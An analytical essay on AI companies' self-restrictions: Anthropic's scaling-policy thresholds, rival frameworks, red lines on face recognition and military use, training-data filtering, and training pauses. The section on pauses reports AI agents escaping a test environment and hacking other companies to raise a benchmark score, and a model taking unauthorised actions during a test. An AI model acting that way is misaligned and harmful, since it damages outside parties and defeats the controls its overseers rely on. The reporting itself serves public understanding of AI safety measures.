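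Anthropic's defenders also note that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and that its risk reports cover some models it has not released. They argue that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In their view, removing that penalty lets the company be frank about what its models can do.

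Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the AI-research threshold gives this some support. The company might have hesitated longer if declaring this had required it to stop, but a declaration without that requirement is also easy to make.

The defenders are right that the old promise was much weaker than it seemed, because the exception would have covered the most likely kind of race. But Anthropic could still have replaced it with something stronger, as the critics argue. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval for models above a certain capability. It could also have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as two months, at the threshold. That would have kept much of the signal while letting the company predict how much the pause would set it back.

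### Stopping clauses at other companies

Anthropic's rivals also combine a rule for stopping with a way out of it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes those specifications itself, so it decides when the halt can end. Astra reached this threshold for cybersecurity in 2026, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

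OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. According to Williams and Freund, the 2024 wording of Anthropic's old exception did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's.

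Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has the bluntest rule, "Stop development". It applies if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. Because of the word "uniquely", the rule does not apply if people can already get the same help from another company's model. Each release by a less careful rival therefore makes the threshold harder to reach.

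Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt similar ones. It did not say how many others would have to, or what it would do if they refused.

In all three, as in Anthropic's policy since 2024, a competitor's carelessness can weaken a company's duty to stop. If every company relaxes its rules in response to the others, a single careless one can loosen the rules for all of them.

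### Vague thresholds

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and replaced both parts with a single new definition in February 2026. It revised that definition in April and July. Anthropic concedes in its record of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A company now crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

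"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If the company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, its effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold in one year. The company must compare the new pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

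The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slows down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the pace might then stay constant instead of accelerating. The reasoning is sensible for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but it also means that AI could take over much of the company's research without meeting the threshold.

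Even a precise definition left room for dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 times from data in the private version of that report. This kind of measurement can hardly distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

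On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that nobody outside the company can check the judgement, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", which under its policy include keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models.

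### Tests that cannot rule out a danger

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Instead, its staff had to make a case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, so when it was uncertain about biological weapons in 2025, it strengthened its safeguards.

It is still uncertain how much biological risk Anthropic's models pose. They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing does not prove that the risk is high, because knowing the biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

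The evidence on AI research also arrives late, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the improvement is over. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

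Anthropic found more mundane failures when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests could have made a model look safer than it was, because they left out basic techniques for getting its best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. It can reasonably assume the model has crossed it if that means adding a better filter. But if it means halting indefinitely, the same rule would stop the company whenever it failed to prove a model safe, and few managers would accept that for long.

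### The power to amend

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the directors approve them after consulting the trustees. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

Frequent revision is partly a virtue, since nobody in 2023 could have foreseen what models would do in 2026, but it also lets a company change a requirement just as it comes due. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic gave the plausible explanation that the main danger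 at this level came from large numbers of users getting help from a model, and that a few employees able to steal one would add little to it. But a company that could not meet the original standard in time could have made the same change.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading lab will move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects labs to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. If that is right, thresholds still make managers look closely at a model, but their judgement decides what happens next.

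California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic meets those requirements through separate documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company could make the policy harder to weaken by delaying any amendment for several months, or by not applying amendments to models already in training. Anthropic has said it will try not to lower its published safety goals just because it is failing to reach them, but it has made no similar promise about its thresholds.

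## Ruling out one specific capability

A company that promises to stop at a danger threshold has to measure whether it has reached it, and may end up arguing over whether research has sped up by 1.97 times or by 2. An organisation can avoid this problem by setting a red line, which is one specific thing it will not build or allow, such as a tool that identifies strangers from a photograph. Anyone can then spot a breach by checking whether the product identifies strangers, without needing a test score.

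A red line leaves the lab free to work on all related capabilities, so the lab usually gives up less than it would under a general stop. The lab still has to define its terms, since people disagree about what counts as a weapon or as mass surveillance. Outsiders can spot a breach only where they can see the product in use, which anyone can do by buying a pair of smart glasses but very few people can do with a model on a classified military network.

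### Identifying strangers by face

Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* distinguishes four things software can do with a face: detect that a picture contains one, group pictures that seem to show the same person, confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and identify a person from a large database, possibly without their consent. Google and Facebook both released products of the milder kinds. They also built tools that identify people from a database, but did not release them to the public.

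Google had built a facial recognition tool by 2011. According to Tech.co's *Mass Facial Recognition Is Horrifying and in Your Future*, Eric Schmidt called it the only technology the company had built and then decided to stop. He said at the time that people could use it in very bad ways as well as good ones.

A source told Business Insider that in 2016 Facebook employees could download a test app that identified anyone on whom the company had enough data, until the company limited it to the user's friends. Facebook denied that the app could ever identify strangers from outside the company. In 2021 Andrew Bosworth, now technology chief of Facebook's parent company Meta, told an internal meeting that a tool for identifying someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

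Privacy law gave both companies a further reason to hold back. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's written consent before collecting measurements of their faces, and people can sue violators for $1,000 or more. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that suggested names for the people in users' photos, and the company paid $650 million. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2024, and Google paid $100 million in Illinois over its photo-grouping feature.

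All of these cases concerned the milder products. A tool for naming strangers would have been much harder to defend, because a passer-by has no chance to consent. Concern for other people and fear of lawsuits were therefore both reasons not to build one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Google made its decision in 2011, before the large lawsuits started, so it is better evidence of concern for other people than Meta's later caution.

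Smaller companies then offered what the large ones had withheld. In 2016, a Russian app matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VK. Clearview AI, a New York start-up founded in 2017, collected about three billion photographs from social networks and other websites and sold police a search engine for them. Few people knew about it until *The New York Times* revealed it in January 2020.

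PimEyes, which started in Poland in 2017, sells face search to the public. Allyn (2023) uploaded a photograph of himself and got back pictures he had not known were online. Kashmir Hill, the reporter who exposed Clearview, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that after an awkward moment on a train, a stranger could photograph you, find out your name and write nasty things about you online.

Lawsuits restricted Clearview but did not shut it down. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company may not give most private businesses or individuals in the United States access to its database, and it had to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, disputed their authority. In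 2025 it settled another American case by giving the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company, because it lacked the cash to pay them. Police in most of the United States can still buy the service.

Google's refusal did not stop others from offering face search, but it probably kept the capability off most people's phones. Clearview and PimEyes have to gather their photographs from the open web, while Facebook already had billions of pictures with names attached. People also have to look for PimEyes and pay for it instead of finding it in an app they use every day.

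Meta's glasses could change this. In 2024, two Harvard students connected a pair to PimEyes and showed they could identify strangers on the street. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature, called NameTag internally, in the glasses' phone app. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that Meta had added core components as early as January. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

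*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code was on 50 million phones. Meta quietly removed it a day after WIRED's report. The company had not promised by then that it would never release a facial recognition feature, so its position in 2026 looks more like hesitation than a decision to rule the feature out. The feature is also more valuable to Meta than it was in 2016, because the company now sells smart glasses.

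### Google's exclusions on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, and Google agreed to help. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract from colleagues or press reports early the next year. Thousands of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, but the protesters feared that those reviewers would use the images to choose targets.

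In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A few days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which listed applications Google would not design or deploy, including weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

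The weapons exclusion covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google could have argued that this did not cover Maven, because the software's main purpose was to sort images. The general rule Google wrote in response to staff objections might therefore have permitted the contract they had objected to.

The rule had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications that the contract required, so the decision was a weak test of the rule.

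Google removed the exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited the global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Managers can now judge each military project on its merits, including those the old list would have ruled out.

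Five months later, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The documents do not establish that Google has built anything its old list would have excluded, but Google had already removed the rule that anyone objecting could have cited.

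The exclusions lasted less than seven years. Staff had forced Google to adopt them but had less power to defend them by 2025. Google had fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Other suppliers had also taken over the work on Maven, so Google had lost business without stopping the project.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Google had promised not to design certain systems, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two uses of a model it had already built and supplied. A lab that doesn't build a system has nothing to hand over. To restrict how a customer uses a model it has supplied, a lab has to rely on a contract, monitoring, or training the model to decline. Anthropic had only the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

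*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history of the dispute, which the two sides mostly agree on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

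In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons tasks in which a mistake could kill people.

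Only the objection to surveillance is lasting. A more reliable model could remove much of the objection to autonomous weapons, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had offered to help the department with research on making such systems reliable. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for these weapons now, but it had not refused to develop the capability.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced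 that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws. It was the first time the government had used such a designation against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

#### The government's argument

The government's case begins with the claim that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters and the managers of an AI company do not. AFPI, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse to work for it. But it argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

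The second part is practical. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said the company had proposed in one meeting that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to its red lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. A commander who has to worry that a supplier will withhold approval, or that a model will suddenly refuse a task, has good reason to want another supplier.

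Anthropic replied that it can't shut down or alter a model once the military has it. The department tests every new version before using it, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch to another company's model. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

Both sides were fighting partly over principle. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on it, but accepting them might have led other suppliers to ask for their own.

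#### The courts

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

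The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might have no switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and the military will need new versions.

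Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as meaning deliberate and deceptive subversion, which would not include restrictions that a contractor states openly in its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018.

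The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that the department could do so. It is a much weaker reason to try to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. But if the appeals ruling stands, a company that sells to the Pentagon and keeps a red line risks losing more than its Pentagon contract.

#### The price of refusing

Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

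Anthropic has kept both exclusions since then. The one on surveillance has so far met the test of being kept even when the consequences of keeping it get worse. The one on weapons is harder to classify, because Anthropic doubted that Claude could do the job safely and so may not have had a capability to forgo.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit what the military can do. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a message to staff as "safety theater".

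### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also rule out a capability by leaving out the data a model would learn it from. This is much closer to refusing to build it than Anthropic's contract terms were, and the developer does not have to monitor how people use the finished model.

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with several partners in February 2025. It was trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms, much as a language model is trained on text, and scientists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to write new sequences. Its makers excluded from the training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect only bacteria.

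This was relatively easy because public databases label each genome with the organism it came from, so the developers could remove whole groups of viruses by name without judging each sequence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes data filtering as the usual safeguard for biological models. The makers of ESM3-open, which models proteins, similarly removed a large set of viral proteins.

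Evo 2's makers found that the exclusion left the model little better than chance at predicting how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses. It still did well on ordinary tasks, such as telling harmful mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. A team that included some of Evo 2's makers also used Evo models to design working viruses that attack bacteria and might one day treat infections. But the makers did not train a second full-size model with the missing viruses included, so nobody can say exactly how much the exclusion reduced the model's ordinary abilities.

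Ruling out this capability made Evo 2 less useful for some research. The model gives little help to a scientist who wants to know how influenza might escape a vaccine, because preparing for a dangerous virus takes much the same knowledge as making one more dangerous.

#### Filtering text

Developers of language models have a harder job because their training data consists of hundreds of millions of documents or more, few of them labeled as dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a filter with two main stages. Simple rules first picked out documents that contained suspicious terms, and a small AI model then classified those documents as ones to keep or remove. The second stage needed more computation, but it applied to only a fraction of the data.

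The researchers trained models of about seven billion parameters with and without the filter, then tested them on "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology closely related to making a weapon but not instructions for making one. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on these questions, and the researchers saw no drop in scores on tests of general knowledge. The filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

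Anthropic published an experiment the same month with a more modest result. Its filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third. Scores on harmless subjects barely changed. OpenAI has also used such a filter, including on the models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download.

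These results are encouraging, but the experimental models were much smaller than frontier models, which may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from general biology and chemistry. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that filtering still works as models grow. Filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. People can sometimes restore an ability that a developer has excluded, although this is generally harder than undoing a safeguard added after training.

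Filtering suits a subject that a company can separate from the rest of its business. Most customers will never miss detailed knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus. No developer could remove knowledge of hacking in the same way, because it is too closely tied to ordinary programming.

### Voice cloning

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a tool that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave the tool to a small group of partners but held back a wider release, citing the danger of fake voices, particularly in an election year. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.

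A year later Voice Engine was still in limited preview, and OpenAI is not known to have released it generally since. But the company has moved from withholding the capability to controlling who can use it, and has begun to let approved business customers create custom voices for its other speech products if the speaker records a statement of consent.

ElevenLabs, then a small start-up, had opened voice cloning to the public in January 2023. A year later, someone used its software to imitate President Biden in phone calls telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. OpenAI kept its own tool out of such schemes by being cautious, but people who wanted to clone voices could still use other software.

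### What kept each line, and what broke it

| Line | What helped to keep it | What weakened or broke it | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no tool for naming strangers | Reputation, privacy law | Smaller companies offered one | Not known to have released one |
| Meta: no tool for naming strangers | Lawsuits, press scrutiny | The feature's value in smart glasses | Exploring it; removed code in June 2026 |
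| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Staff protest | Competition, military customers, weaker staff | Removed in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Leaders' convictions, reputation | Pressure from the Pentagon | Kept; court case continues |
| Evo 2: no viruses that infect animals or plants | The model never saw the data | Scientists' need to study those viruses | Kept in the released model |
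| OpenAI: no general release of Voice Engine | Fear of fraud and election fakes | Rivals, demand from businesses | Custom voices for approved customers |

Law worked best against companies with a lot to lose. Illinois law let ordinary people sue, and Facebook had the money to pay them and a reputation to protect. Clearview had little of either, so the same law narrowed its market without ending its business. For Anthropic, the law has mainly been a threat, because the government used its procurement rules against the company when it would not drop a restriction.

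Customers can push a company toward a capability or away from it. Many people would object to a phone app that names strangers, which gives a consumer company a reason not to build one. Police forces wanted that capability and kept Clearview in business. The Pentagon had unusual power as a customer because it could cancel its own contracts with Anthropic and also threaten Anthropic's sales to other firms.

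Staff pressure worked at Google in 2018 because thousands of employees objected to a small contract that managers could afford to lose. It was much less effective once military work had become a larger business and the company had shown that it would fire protesters. In March 2026, a year after Google removed its own exclusions, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

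Large companies often continued to withhold a capability even when a small rival offered it. Google did not release its own face search in response to PimEyes, and OpenAI held back Voice Engine even though ElevenLabs already sold voice cloning. A large company has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, and it can earn money in many other ways. Large companies were more likely to give in when a rival of the same size wanted the same customer, as with the Pentagon's contracts.

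These exclusions also differ in how much work it takes to reverse them. Google's leaders ended their weapons exclusions by editing a web page. Meta could probably add NameTag to its app again with an ordinary update. Evo 2's makers would have to collect the excluded genomes and train the model on them, which would take time and involve many people who might object.

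## Delaying a training run or the use of AI to improve AI

A delay is easier to undo than an exclusion like Evo 2's, because it ends on its own unless somebody extends it. A company that delays a training run still expects to build the model and loses only time. How much the delay achieves depends on what the company does with that time and how much of its other work continues.

Postponing pretraining delays the next large model and some revenue, and may reduce the company's lead. The company can still use the chips for reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, or for small experiments that test ideas for the postponed run. Its researchers can also keep using current models to write code and analyse results. When the run starts, it may have a better design than it would have had on the original date, which would make up for some of the lost time.

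Pausing reinforcement learning delays models that are closer to release, while researchers can keep planning the next pretraining run. A company can also finish a model but wait before letting its own researchers use it. This need not delay the model's release, and it slows only the research the model would have sped up.

### Why companies talk about slowing self-improvement

Much of the companies' talk of slowing down is now about recursive self-improvement. Once AI does most of the research itself, each better model shortens the time to the next one. People then have less time to test each model and fix the problems they find, and may eventually not understand how the newest one was developed.

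In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors, according to Axios. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

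Amodei describes self-improvement as a range of activities. Companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would then build the next model, all without human intervention. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

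Safeguards on release do little to slow AI self-improvement. A model that speeds up research is valuable to the company before any customer has seen it, and outsiders know least about internal use. To slow it, a company has to hold back either the training of its next model or its own use of the latest one.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

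OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI took these measures because of the breach and because tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

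The two-week pause ended after OpenAI worked on its research environments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. OpenAI is not known to have needed outside approval to end the pause.

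The interruptions continued after the fixes. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, shortly before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the company had also delayed its next flagship model.

Anthropic similarly paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it encountered evidence of a connection to the live internet. Anthropic then built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters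 by default.

Both summer pauses show that companies can stop valuable training at short notice. They are weaker evidence that companies will do so to protect other people, because a company whose agents break into other businesses also risks lawsuits and lost customers. The breaches had also made the danger obvious, so managers did not have to rely on a forecast.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

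The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different in that, by his account, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would postpone it further if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

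Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of others from the same teams had already moved to alignment and security work indefinitely, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and delayed general releases of new ones until its misuse filters improved.

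Much of the security work is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that, by the time of the announcement, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built very tightly restricted computing clusters. Deutscher reports that the company is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code. These measures are useful even if the delay barely slows AI progress, because anyone who stole the model would get years of Anthropic's work without its safeguards.

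Smaller-scale research continued. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that this would let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". He still called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The stock market put little visible pressure on the company in the first days after it announced the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. A newly listed share can move that much for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that the delay did the company no harm. The delay will be harder to maintain if a rival releases a much better model before Anthropic is satisfied with its own security.

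### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also decided that, for the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of future ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the delay an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit. During the 14 days, the company can still use the new model for safety research and older models for everything.

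Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier AI company. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could increase it substantially. He likens it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own, presumably because rivals that did not wait would gain on it with every new model.

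A control rod can stop a reaction completely, but the waiting period cannot stop AI research, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce a new model at its present speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. (These numbers are invented.) During a 14-day wait, researchers work at half the speed the new model would allow. They get through as much as they could have done with it in 7 days, so the wait costs them 7 days and not 14. The table shows when each model would arrive:

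| New model | No wait | 14-day wait, research continues with the previous model | All research stops for 14 days after each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 194 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 238 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 267 |

More generally, if the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research g times as fast, each wait costs:

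w × (1 − 1/g)

With w = 14 and g = 2, this gives 7 days. If a new model speeds research up by only 10%, the result is about 1.3 days. Waiting therefore loses the most time when each model is much more useful to researchers than the last. The losses also add up over several models, so the fourth model in the example arrives 21 days late even though no single wait lasts longer than 14.

### How much time the delays would buy

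The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a much more detailed model of how AI research could speed itself up. The group used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) to estimate the effects of Anthropic's decisions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) presents a separate analysis using the same model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

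| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
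| 60–90-day wait for each model | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The figure for the pretraining delay, 2 to 3 days, is only about a twentieth of six weeks. The delay happens once, and research to improve the next model continues throughout, so better methods and increasingly helpful AI tools can make up for most of the late start. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

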